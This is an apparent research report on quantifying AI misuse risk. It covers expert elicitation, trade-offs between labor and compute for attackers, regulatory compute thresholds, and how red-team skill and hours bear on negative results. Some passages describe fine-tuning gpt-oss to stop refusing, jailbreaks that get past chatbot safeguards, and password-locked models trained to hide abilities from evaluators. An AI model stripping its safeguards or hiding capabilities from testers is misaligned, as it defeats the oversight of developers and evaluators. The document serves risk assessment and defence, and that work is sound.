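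The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or attempts, than about probabilities, partly because quantities have no upper limit. One expert's value for the risk with AI was a third of the baseline the researchers supplied. On the scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their quantities were up to 70% lower. Multiplied together, these differences could make the human estimate of the increase in risk more than ten times the simulated one. Inputs based on attacker time are therefore among the least certain parts of the model.

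In an earlier pilot, the question did not specify how much time the attackers had. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) asked experts how likely a criminal group was to develop and deploy malware successfully with a given AI model. The baseline without AI was 25%. For a model that could solve a hacking exercise that took the fastest human team about four hours, three experts in one discussion group gave final estimates of 55% to 60%, while two in the other group said 33%. The first group thought such a model would make up for the criminals' limited skills. The second thought that isolated exercises reveal little about real operations and that few criminals know how to use a model well. Participants also asked how long the attackers had. Without an answer, each may have been estimating a different point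 on the time-cost curve.

Experts might find it easier to compare the phases of an attack than to estimate the hours each one takes. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) describes a study that asked for the relative cost of each phase of past attacks, including time, effort and knowledge. The answers help identify the phases where AI could save an attacker the most, but turning them into a risk estimate would still require knowing how long at least one phase took.

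Outside review can catch some mistakes. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) tested this by giving an expert reviewer a scenario with three falsified estimates. In all three cases, the reviewer's comments were closer to the original estimate than to the false one. But the reviewer knew that some values might be false, and would probably have been less suspicious in an ordinary review.

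Estimates of working time can be far off even for familiar, legal work. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a finance professional's estimates for a set of financial modeling tasks averaged 12.5 hours, but analysts took more than 18 hours on average, with a range from 6.5 to 35. Some of the extra time came from instructions the analysts had to follow. Underestimating attackers' hours in the same way would make p(t) too high, because they would take longer to finish than assumed.

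Forecasts of success have also been too high. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters and experts to predict the results of the laboratory trial with 153 novices. The median forecast was that 12% of the participants without language models would complete three core tasks, but 7% did. Respondents also expected the language models to help more than they did. In the uplift model, overestimating unaided success makes the assistant look safer and overestimating its help makes it look more dangerous, so the two errors partly cancel out.

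Researchers can also ask people to estimate the final risk directly. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain capabilities. Such an estimate avoids multiplying several uncertain inputs, but a developer can't use it to work out how much the risk would fall if safeguards added 100 hours to an attacker's work.

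## How far can compute replace skilled labor?

An attacker may be able to make up for a lack of skill with more computing. Suppose a novice and an engineer both fine-tune the small model from the invented Kalamang example. Each has to choose a learning rate, which controls how much every training step changes the model, and the number of passes through the training data. The engineer knows from experience which five combinations are worth trying. The novice runs a script that tries 100 combinations and keeps the one with the best translations. If each attempt takes two GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour), the engineer uses 10 GPU-hours and the novice uses 200, so the novice makes up for the missing experience with 190 extra GPU-hours.

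This works because the script can score each version of the model by comparing its translations with known ones. The script would not help if the novice had paired the Kalamang sentences with the wrong English ones. All 100 versions would then translate badly, and so would another 1,000, until someone checked the data and noticed the mistake.

### The elasticity of substitution

Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. Let L be an attacker's labor and C the attacker's compute, both relative to a reference attacker who has one unit of each. A common formula for the result, Q, is:

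*Q = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)*

The reference attacker gets a result of 1. Labor and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. When σ is exactly 1, ρ is zero and the formula becomes Q = √(LC).

Now take an attacker who has a quarter of the reference labor and wants the same result:

- With σ = 2, ρ is ½. The equation ½√¼ + ½√C = 1 gives √C = 1.5, so the attacker needs 2.25 times the reference compute.
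- With σ = 1, the equation √(¼C) = 1 gives C = 4.
- With σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes Q = 2/(1/L + 1/C), which here is 2/(4 + 1/C). Even unlimited compute brings Q only to 0.5, so no amount is enough.

| Labor | Compute needed if σ = 2 | Compute needed if σ = 1 | Compute needed if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters | 1.29 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| Half | 1.67 | 2 | No amount is enough |
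| A quarter | 2.25 | 4 | No amount is enough |
| None | 4 | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |

An attacker who is only slightly short of labor needs about the same compute in all three cases. The cases diverge when labor is very scarce, so experiments with small changes in labor would reveal little about σ. The formula is only an approximation, because the bottom row implies that with σ = 2, four times the compute would succeed with no human work, when in practice a person must at least start the computer.

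How much we can infer from a compute budget alone depends on σ. With σ = 2, anyone with four times the reference compute can reach the capability, however little labor they have. But a small compute budget rules nobody out, because an attacker with four times the reference labor needs no compute. With σ = 1, more of either input can always make up for less of the other, so a compute figure alone doesn't show who can reach the capability. With σ = 0.5, anyone with less than half the reference compute will fail, however much labor they put in. A low compute limit is then reassuring, but a high one doesn't put the capability within reach of people who have less than half the reference labor.

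### Estimates from AI companies

The closest measurements of σ come from research at AI companies. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied whether AI systems that do research could rapidly speed up AI progress without more chips. They collected 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year.

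Their method assumes that companies choose the cheapest mix of staff and compute for their research. Let K be research compute, H the number of staff, w the average wage and r the price of compute. The formula then implies:

*ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant*

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily companies replace labor with compute. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company will increase its compute per employee by about σ%. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which makes compute and labor strong substitutes. During the period they studied, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies in their data used far more of it per employee.

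As a company's best AI models grow, it may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. In a second version of their model, Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its largest AI models. The cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labor achieves nothing without more experiments.

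The first estimate also depends on the data and method used. It fell to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu used only the years from 2020 onward, and to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but a value below 1 would mean that compute and labor are complements, not substitutes. The margin of error for the 0.89 estimate includes 1, so it doesn't clearly support either conclusion.

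Earlier work in the debate borrowed estimates from other industries. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* cites an estimate of about 0.7 for labor and capital in American manufacturing. The table applies each estimate to the attacker with a quarter of the reference labor and keeps the formula's equal weights.

| Source of the estimate | σ | Compute needed for the same result |
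|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and Wu, raw compute | 2.58 | 2.1 times |
| The same, from 2020 onward | 1.49 | 2.6 times |
| The same, with different compute prices | 0.89 | 5.3 times |
| American manufacturing, cited by Forethought | 0.7 | 49 times |
| Whitfill and Wu, large experiments | About 0 | No amount is enough |

The data are too weak to choose between these rows. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, and Whitfill and Wu warn that it could make the second estimate "badly wrong". It also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, which may explain much of its very close fit. The staff figures include people who don't do research, and some of the wage figures come from job postings.

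Both authors later helped write *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a broader paper on AI that speeds up AI research. It calls the 2025 findings "inconclusive" and suggests that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also leaves the question open. It assumes that the different tasks within research are complements but doesn't model experimental compute as a possible bottleneck.

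A red team could run the randomized experiment on a harmless task such as translating Kalamang. The groups would need to have very different inputs, because the effects of merely doubling one input would be hard to tell apart in a small sample. In the formula, that raises the result by 46% with σ = 2, 41% with σ = 1 and 33% with σ = 0.5.

Even a precise estimate for AI companies might not apply to attackers. The companies look for new methods and test them at great expense on their largest models, while an attacker can apply published methods to a finished model. This probably makes large experiments less of a bottleneck for the attacker. On the other hand, the companies already have skilled staff, so their choices show how they weigh hiring another researcher against buying more chips, not how well they could manage without experts. Whitfill and Wu also treat all labor as equal in quality,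 so their σ doesn't separate the effect of having fewer labor hours from the effect of lacking a skill.

### A 40% improvement for less than $36

A Princeton University study shows that a little compute can substantially improve an AI agent's performance when a computer can check the results. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested an open-weight model with an existing scaffold on 36 exercises from a hacking competition for high school students. The agent solved 58% of the exercises in a single attempt, on average. With eight hours on one H100, a graphics processor common in data centers, the researchers raised its performance to above 81%, a relative improvement of more than 40% over this baseline. The compute cost less than $36.

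Wei and colleagues compared five ways of spending the compute, including more attempts, longer attempts and further training on the agent's own successes. Automatically revising the prompt after each failure worked best. The researchers gave the agent no outside knowledge or help from a stronger model, so that any improvement would come from the model itself.

Part of the gain comes from a change in scoring, because the baseline allows one attempt while the improved score counts an exercise as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. That is realistic when an attacker can retry freely, such as when analyzing a downloaded file, but less so for a live system that locks an account after a few failures. When only one attempt is possible, the attacker has to improve the agent beforehand, which Wei and colleagues found tends to take more compute.

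The $36 also leaves out all the human work. Someone had to set up the agent, divide the exercises into practice and test sets, remove ten unsolvable ones, and write the programs that revised the prompts and retrained the model. The researchers tried each method at many settings, then picked the best result that fit within eight GPU-hours. An attacker who didn't already know the best setting would have to pay for some of that search too, so the true cost is higher than $36 by an unknown amount. More labor could also have improved the results, since a real attacker can read the failed attempts and correct the agent by hand.

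Wei and colleagues argue that these methods could help less sophisticated attackers because they rely on the agent improving itself. This is plausible for someone who can obtain working code, but the study didn't test it because no novices took part. *The “Bubble” of Risk*, Wei's summary of the research, describes the range of things an attacker could make a model do as a bubble that grows with the attacker's options. Wei calls compute an "imperfect, but convenient" way to measure the bubble.

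### Gains expressed as training compute

An older study, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), reviewed techniques for improving finished models. It measured both the compute each technique required and the extra training compute that would have produced the same improvement. If a model trained with compute C performs as well after the modification as an unmodified model trained with C′, the "compute-equivalent gain" is C′/C.

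One example in the review is Toolformer, a small model that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% of the compute of the original training. Toolformer then beat GPT-3, which had used about 20 times as much training compute, on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, so its gain on those tests was more than 20. Most of the techniques in the review had gains above 5, and fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the original training compute. Some techniques also increased the compute needed to run the model, sometimes by a factor of 100 or more.

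Davidson and colleagues based these figures on other researchers' published results and had little confidence in any single one. The models are also several generations old. More importantly for a labor budget, Davidson and colleagues did not estimate how much human labor the techniques took to develop. Toolformer, for example, required researchers to work out how to teach a model to use tools, and that idea replaced a 20-fold increase in training compute. The gains are therefore better evidence that skilled labor can replace compute than the reverse.

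### Limits in company policy and law

Several rules nevertheless express the size of a modification in compute or money. The first version of Anthropic's scaling policy, from September 2023, required stricter safeguards for a model that had certain dangerous capabilities, or would have them after further work costing "less than 1% of the total training cost". That work could include fine-tuning, scaffolding and prompting, using the best techniques Anthropic knew of at the time.

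This is close to the definition of a reachable capability, with the budget set at 1% and the attacker's knowledge equal to Anthropic's. But the policy doesn't specify whether the training cost includes salaries. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. Including them would raise the limit by about half.

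A limit set as a percentage of training cost also makes the assumed attacker richer as models become more expensive, even though real attackers have no more money than before. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the compute used to train GPT-4, and 1% of that is $500,000, which is within the budget of RAND's level 3 attackers. For a model that cost $1 billion, the limit would be $10 million, the full budget at level 4. Anthropic has rewritten the policy several times since, and the current version, in force since July 2026, describes low-skill attackers by their education.

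The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Fine-tuning such a model would have created a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The bill calculated both costs from the average market price of cloud computing, so its dollar amounts left out labor.

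The bill also covered models with smaller changes. The law firm Pillsbury notes that its definition of "covered model derivatives" included unmodified copies and copies with changes other than fine-tuning. An early draft went further. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, a model could have a "hazardous capability" under that draft even if the capability appeared only after fine-tuning and other modifications.

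The European Union's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, and someone who modifies the model can become a provider too. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, which the Commission expects to be rare. The legal test is whether the modification is significant, and WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) calls the one-third figure an "indicative criterion" for this. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for others, according to the law firm Freshfields.

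The Princeton budget was far below all these thresholds. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at the precision typically used for training, so eight hours allow at most about 3 × 10^19 operations. That is about a million times less than SB 1047's threshold for fine-tuning and more than 1,000 times less than the lower European one. The two laws reasonably use their thresholds to decide who is responsible for a model, but a modification below the threshold may still bring out a dangerous capability.

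### Compute or labor?

Lawmakers have practical reasons to prefer compute. An operation is the same unit everywhere, and cloud providers record how much computing their customers buy. A company can also estimate its compute without finding out what its model can do. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines give two methods for such estimates, one based on the hardware and the other on the model's architecture. There is no comparable way to measure labor, as the wide range of estimates from Anthropic's usage logs showed.

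These advantages mostly apply to companies that keep records. Nobody can audit an attacker in advance, so evaluators have to assume values for both the attacker's compute and labor hours. A red team can record both its own labor hours and its GPU-hours.

The argument for measuring labor is that it is often scarcer than compute. Almost anyone can afford $36, but not everyone knows how to spend it well. AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and finds that current methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks, so someone has to redo part of the work for each new model. The argument is weaker for tasks where a computer can check every attempt. AI agents weaken it further because they use compute to do work that would otherwise take human labor.

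As long as estimates of σ range from about zero to more than 2, neither labor hours nor compute can serve as a proxy for the other. A budget should therefore report them separately, even if a law uses only one.

### Money as a common unit

Another option is to measure both compute and labor in money. METR (2026) did this to compare AI agents with human researchers. It added up the costs of labor, running the agents and computing for experiments, then looked for the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which humans and agents achieve the same improvement. The test problem was NanoGPT, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Answers from two experienced contributors implied that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or $2,400 at $150 per hour.

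The agents' horizons were between $0 and $3,000, even though METR spent more than $10,000 on the runs. At budgets above an agent's horizon, a human would have achieved more with the same money. METR considers the human costs very uncertain, and most of the agents' spending went to experiments that a better setup could have made cheaper. Still, the result fits the pattern in which compute replaces some labor and then stops helping.

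The same wage can convert an attacker's compute budget into labor time. The Princeton study's $36 for eight hours implies about $4.50 per GPU-hour in 2025. At that price, an hour of an engineer's work costs as much as 33 GPU-hours, and the study's entire compute budget would pay for about 14 minutes of work. If the price of a GPU-hour halved, an hour of work would cost as much as 67 GPU-hours, so a budget in dollars should be reported with its date.

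Suppose the reference attacker uses 60 hours of labor and 2,000 GPU-hours. The labor and the compute each cost $9,000, for a total of $18,000. An attacker who uses a quarter of the labor spends $2,250 on labor and needs more compute to get the same result.

| σ | GPU-hours needed | Cost of compute | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,500 | $20,250 | $22,500 |
| 1 | 8,000 | $36,000 | $38,250 |
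| 0.5 | No number is enough | – | – |

An attacker with $18,000 can get the reference result if they can buy both compute and skilled labor at these prices. An attacker with the same money who can't find more than 15 hours of skilled labor would fail in all three cases. A total in dollars therefore assumes that the attacker can hire people, which may be the least realistic part of the conversion. Renting a graphics processor takes a credit card, while hiring an engineer for a crime means finding one who is willing and won't go to the police.

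Wages cause another problem when attackers do the work themselves. In the Kalamang example, the novice's 400 hours would cost $8,000 at $20 an hour, while the engineer's 60 hours cost $9,000. A labor budget of $8,500 would cover the novice's work but not the engineer's, even though the engineer could finish in less than a sixth of the time. If neither is paid, both have a labor cost of zero, and the dollar figure no longer distinguishes between them.

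## What do red-team staffing and hours assume about attackers?

Developers often defend the release of a model with a negative result: a red team tried to bring out a dangerous capability and failed. They reason that because this team failed in this time, attackers of the stated tier will fail too. That conclusion holds only if:

- the testers are at least as skilled as the attackers
- they are at least as motivated
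- their equipment, money and access to the model are at least as good
- they work for enough hours
- the attackers are not far more numerous than the testers.

### Skill, motivation and access

In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the hypothetical developer hires contractors for their skill at evading safeguards. It also runs a public competition so that people with different backgrounds try different approaches. A record of getting past safeguards is better evidence of skill than a degree, but it doesn't show that someone can fine-tune a model or knows any biology.

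The safety case compares the average tester with the average novice, so it can overlook exceptionally skilled attackers. Suppose novices' skill is normally distributed and the average tester is two standard deviations above the average novice. Then about 2.3% of novices, or about 23 in a group of 1,000, are more skilled than the average tester.

Testers may also have reasons not to succeed. A successful attack could delay a release, so Clymer and colleagues exclude people who own shares in the developer. The contractors receive a flat wage plus a bonus for the risk they demonstrate, and the developer drops those who do much worse than the others. People in the public competition earn money only for the harmful requests they get the assistant to fulfill. These payments stand in for a motive the testers don't have. It is hard to say how large a prize would make a tester as persistent as someone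 who has spent months planning an attack.

The testers may use anything a novice could, including other AI models, research papers, black markets and a cash budget. They must know at least as much about the safeguards as a novice would. For example, if the developer will describe its safeguards publicly at release, it has to give the testers that description in advance. Because testers can't break the law, experts adjust part of the result to account for illegal methods.

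Some of the rules give testers more help than real attackers would get. Testers can start with the easiest requests, and they see a score for every answer they submit, so they know when they have succeeded. A real novice may not notice that an answer is wrong, like many participants in the Oxford study of medical advice. The developer could make the test more realistic by heavily penalizing wrong submissions, or easier by telling testers in advance what information to look for. Clymer and colleagues compromise: testers don't know the answers but can submit one every five minutes without a penalty.

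A developer can check a red team by giving it a model whose abilities are known. In its 2024 elicitation guidelines, METR suggests trying the whole procedure on a reference model such as GPT-4. It also mentions "password-locked" models, which researchers train to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. If a team without the password can't bring out the hidden ability, its failure to find an ability in a new model is weak evidence that the model lacks it. METR adds that, ideally, a second team would then try to improve on the first team's result.

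### OpenAI's attack on its own model

OpenAI simulated an unusually strong attacker before it released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, in 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an adversary with technical expertise, knowledge of machine learning and strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. This adversary can collect specialized data and has a seven-figure dollar budget for GPU-hours, but lacks the expertise and compute to train a similar model from scratch.

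At the $4.50 per GPU-hour implied by the Princeton study, a seven-figure sum buys about 220,000 to 2.2 million GPU-hours. Even the low end of that sum, $1 million, equals the entire budget of RAND's level 3 attackers, and the high end is close to the $10 million limit of level 4.

The researchers used OpenAI's most effective internal training methods on the larger of the two gpt-oss models. They trained one version to stop refusing harmful requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero. They trained another to do as well as possible on biology, with a web browser and specialist data, and a third on 264 hacking exercises.

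The researchers compared the modified gpt-oss with three other open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. For biology, they used a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests, to represent what an attacker could get by evading its safeguards. OpenAI had already placed o3 below its "High" threshold, so a modified gpt-oss that did no better would probably be below that threshold too.

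| Comparison | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss before the extra training | Substantial gains on many tests, partly because refusals stopped | Slight gain on professional-level exercises, within the margin of error |
| o3 | One point better on one internal test and worse on the others; similar on average in outside tests | No better on any test |
| Other open-weight models | Generally the most capable, sometimes by a margin too small to be meaningful | Not compared |
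| Human experts | Better on one set of long-form questions, worse at finding errors in laboratory protocols | Not compared |

The hardest cybersecurity tests took place in simulated computer networks, where every model scored zero unless it received hints. No other method the researchers tried raised the hacking scores by more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level exercise to solve 75% of them. An attacker might be able to make that many attempts when searching downloaded code for weaknesses, but that many attempts on a live system could attract attention.

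In the hacking tests, the model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up too soon, rather than because it lacked hacking skill. Its general training had already covered time management, tool use and persistence extensively, so Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that more hacking practice made little difference. They concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities available from open-weight models but would not substantially advance them. The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

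### How far the gpt-oss result extends

The study reports neither how many people did the fine-tuning nor how many hours they worked. The paper has five authors, and its acknowledgments list eight other people who helped with training, testing and coordination. If all 13 had worked on it full time, one week would have come to 520 skilled labor hours, only a few times the labor of a RAND level 2 operation, and three months to about 6,500, which is close to level 3. Wallace and colleagues do describe the people who provided a human score for one of the biology tests, who were 12 experts with doctorates and at least a year of laboratory experience.

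The compute figure is also incomplete. It describes what the imagined adversary could spend, and the paper doesn't report what OpenAI spent itself.

The evidence on skill is stronger. Few attackers can match OpenAI's staff at reinforcement learning, and Wallace and colleagues note that building some of the biology datasets probably took more expertise than a novice has. The result is therefore strong evidence about novices working alone with the methods of the time, but weaker evidence about a state program that employs its own biologists. A well-staffed attacker could work on three limitations that they acknowledge: their training data was fairly small and incomplete, their scaffolds were simple, and they did not try to restore the biological knowledge OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

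OpenAI's researchers were also testing their employer's product, the conflict of interest that the safety case is meant to avoid. Nothing in the paper suggests that they held back. SecureBio, a nonprofit, helped run some of the biology tests on the finished versions, but those tests could not show whether a different team would have trained a more capable version.

Wallace and colleagues did not give the other open-weight models the same malicious fine-tuning as gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do with those models. The comparison therefore makes gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was. But a small increase in capability over existing models is reassuring only if those models are safe. The researchers warn that a series of releases could reach the "High" level even if each one adds little.

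No published 2026 study seems to repeat this test on a newer open-weight model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is a joint work of the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. It argues that misuse of the largest open-weight models is mainly a risk from well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning those models takes substantial compute and expertise. If so, a strong adversary like OpenAI's is the right one to simulate.

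But Tse and colleagues write about open-weight models whose abilities approach or match the best available. OpenAI could compare gpt-oss with a more capable model that it already considered safe enough. The developer of a leading open-weight model may have no such model, and would then have to rely more on its red team's skill and hours.

### What developers disclose about their testers

Labor hours are often reported for tests of safeguards, as they were for the 2026 tests of Anthropic's classifiers and GPT-5.5. Comparable figures are harder to find for tests of dangerous capabilities.

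The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published in May to explain how it complies with new laws, lists several kinds of evidence that a model has or hasn't reached a threshold. They include red-teaming by human experts, consultations with experts and resource-intensive outside evaluations. The passage doesn't give a number of people or hours for any of them.

Outside evaluators' access to models before release has ranged from none to more than 20 business days. These figures don't show how many people did the testing or what skills they had. Suppose a developer reports that "an expert red team tested the model for two weeks". The team could be two biologists who had never fine-tuned a model and worked 160 hours in total, or ten machine-learning engineers who worked 800. If both teams failed, the results would be evidence about attackers with different skills and amounts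 of time.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded 12 companies' policies partly on how they describe red teams that search for unknown risks. To score well, a company had to explain what time, resources, access and expertise the team has and why they are adequate. For internal teams, G42, Amazon and Nvidia scored 10% and the other nine scored zero. For outside teams, Amazon scored 10% and the rest scored zero. Companies may do more in practice than their policies promise, but outsiders can't judge how much a negative result means if they know nothing about the team that produced it.

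### Rules about matching the attacker

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers who tests a model and how they elicit its capabilities. According to the Future of Life Institute, elicitation must match that of potential misusers, be at least state of the art, and suit the model's expected use. Companies that sign the code must also reduce the risk that the model deceives its testers. Their options include fine-tuning, better scaffolding and more compute while the model runs.

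The code also requires independent outside evaluators, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). A company can do without them only if the model has already proved comparably safe or if the company made reasonable efforts to find evaluators and failed. The evaluators must have relevant academic or professional expertise, and the company must give them adequate access, for instance to the version of the model with the fewest safety measures. METR's (2025) template for complying with the code has separate headings for qualified teams and adequate resources.

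A company has to decide which attackers its red team is trying to match. A small team of engineers might match a novice within weeks, but few companies could assemble a team to match RAND's level 5 attacker, a group of 1,000 people working for years.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, tests should similarly approximate everything that the adversary in its threat model could get out of the AI model. To reach the high end of what attackers are likely to do, testers use the most capable settings, the best available scaffolds and a version that almost never refuses. They also fine-tune the model if OpenAI plans to release the weights.

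OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because methods keep improving. To conclude that a model is below a threshold, it therefore has to add a safety margin for what its testers missed. In its newer framework, OpenAI mentions such margins without giving their size, and says it has treated some models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that they had.

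The assessment of 12 companies also graded how well each policy explains that the company's elicitation is thorough enough to match potential attackers.

| Companies | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% |
| Anthropic, Microsoft | 75% |
| G42, Google DeepMind, Meta | 50% |
| Amazon | 25% |
| Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI | 0% |

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave OpenAI 90% for describing several elicitation strategies with expertise. A full score requires reasons to think that the tests show the most that attackers could achieve with their resources, along with details such as the compute used for fine-tuning. The criterion doesn't mention labor hours, so a company can score well without stating how long its testers work or how long it expects attackers to work.

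In 2024, METR proposed an example protocol for testing whether an AI system could do serious harm on its own. METR meant it to be feasible for a small team in about a month with a few million dollars. A team of five would work about 830 hours in that time, or a tenth of the labor of a RAND level 3 operation.

Because a month of elicitation might not find everything a model can do, METR proposed that evaluators adjust the measured score for what further months might add, then compare the adjusted score with the threshold. METR could not yet defend a complete set of thresholds. As a very conservative starting point, it suggested that a model was unlikely to pose a substantial risk if its score corresponded to tasks that take a person less than an hour, a level that today's leading models far exceed.

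### The numbers problem

A team can be better than any individual attacker and still miss what a crowd would find. Suppose each hour of work has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, whoever does it. Ten testers who work 40 hours each spend 400 hours in total, and their chance of at least one success is:

*1 − (1 − 1/10,000)⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 4%*

The developer then releases the model, and 100,000 people each try for one hour. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is:

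*1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.995%*

On average, ten of them do. The test would have missed the problem 96% of the time, so a negative result should barely change anyone's mind. If a developer thinks before the test that there is a 50% chance the model has this weakness and a 50% chance that no amount of work would succeed, 400 hours without a success should lower the first estimate only to 49%.

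A larger test helps, but it has to be much larger than the attack. As in the classifier tests, H hours without a success put the 95% upper limit on the success rate at ln 20/H per hour. If attackers work A hours in total at that rate, their chance of at least one success is 1 − exp(−A ln 20/H). To keep this chance at or below q, the testers need:

*H ≥ A × ln 20 / (−ln(1 − q))*

| Highest acceptable chance that any attacker succeeds | Hours of testing per hour of attack |
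|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 |
| 20% | 13 |
| 5% | 58 |
| 1% | 298 |

To conclude that a single attacker working for 100 hours has at most a 5% chance of success, testers would have to work about 5,800 hours without succeeding. At the $150 an hour that METR used for human researchers, this would cost about $880,000. For the crowd of 100,000, meeting the same standard would take 5.8 million hours and cost about $880 million.

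Testers who are more skilled than the attackers need fewer hours. If testers succeed 58 times as often per hour as attackers do, they can meet the 5% standard with only as many hours as all the attackers combined. But the developer has to measure that advantage. If it assumes a 58-fold advantage and the real one is fivefold, the test would need almost 12 times as many hours to meet the standard.

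The calculation fits a search for a lucky find, such as a prompt that gets past a chatbot's refusals, but not work that one person or team has to sustain. In the invented Kalamang example, the engineer needs 60 hours to pass a score of 40, and 100,000 engineers who each stop after one hour would all fall short. The number of attackers also doesn't matter if the model can't do the task under any modification they have the resources to make.

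Most people who try to get around a public chatbot's safeguards don't plan to hurt anyone. They still matter because, as Clymer and colleagues point out, they may share a jailbreak that a malicious novice then uses. Far fewer people can fine-tune the largest open-weight models, so the number of people trying is probably less of a problem there, but Tse and colleagues note that one modified version can spread to many users.

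### Testing after release and the cost of caution

Clymer and colleagues respond to the growing number of attackers by continuing the test after release. Red-team members can search for months, look for new methods online and buy jailbreaks on the black market. The developer also pays anyone who reports a jailbreak, so some of the crowd become testers. With a 1 in 10,000 chance per hour, the first success comes after 10,000 hours on average, when the crowd of 100,000 has spent only a tenth of its hours. If the person who finds the jailbreak reports it, the developer may be able to fix the problem before attackers learn of it.

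The developer must also avoid tailoring the safeguards to its own testers, because such safeguards might stop the methods these testers prefer but miss the ones other people would try. Clymer and colleagues therefore allow the developer to train against the red team's attacks only through the same routine patching that it will use after release.

Continued testing is less useful for open-weight models, because the developer can't withdraw or repair copies people have already downloaded. Tse and colleagues conclude that lower capability levels should trigger a response before release for these models than for closed ones.

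Caution at every step can lead to the wrong decision, however. Suppose a developer requires safeguards to hold for 100 hours against a novice, and its testers get through in 60. If the testers are five times as fast as novices, a novice would need 300 hours, three times the requirement. If the developer treated its testers' hours as novices' hours, it would conclude that the safeguards had failed, and would delay a useful model or spend money on stronger safeguards.

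METR's 2024 protocol limits this burden by using a strict threshold as an early warning. When a model crosses it, the developer can often pause and run a longer, more precise test before adding expensive safeguards. The developer therefore spends thousands of hours on testing only when a shorter test has raised concern. METR warns that developers would then face intense pressure to design the second test to give the result they want.

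## How do shared tools and AI agents change what an hour buys?

Estimates of attacker hours go out of date when someone publishes a better tool, and AI agents can reduce the hours further by doing part of the work.

### First-time and repeat costs

In the invented Kalamang example, the engineer fine-tunes a model for 60 hours until it scores above 40, and spends most of that time finding out what works. Repeating the process with the same data and settings might take two hours.

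Smartcard evaluators score the work of finding an attack separately from the work of repeating it, using their own version of the Common Criteria points. Identification points cover finding the attack and showing that it works. Exploitation points cover repeating it on another card, which evaluators assume a different attacker does by following the first one's instructions. They then add the two scores. The general manual has only one score per attack, so a published tool lowers that score, as in IPA's two examples, where the total fell from 12 points to 3.

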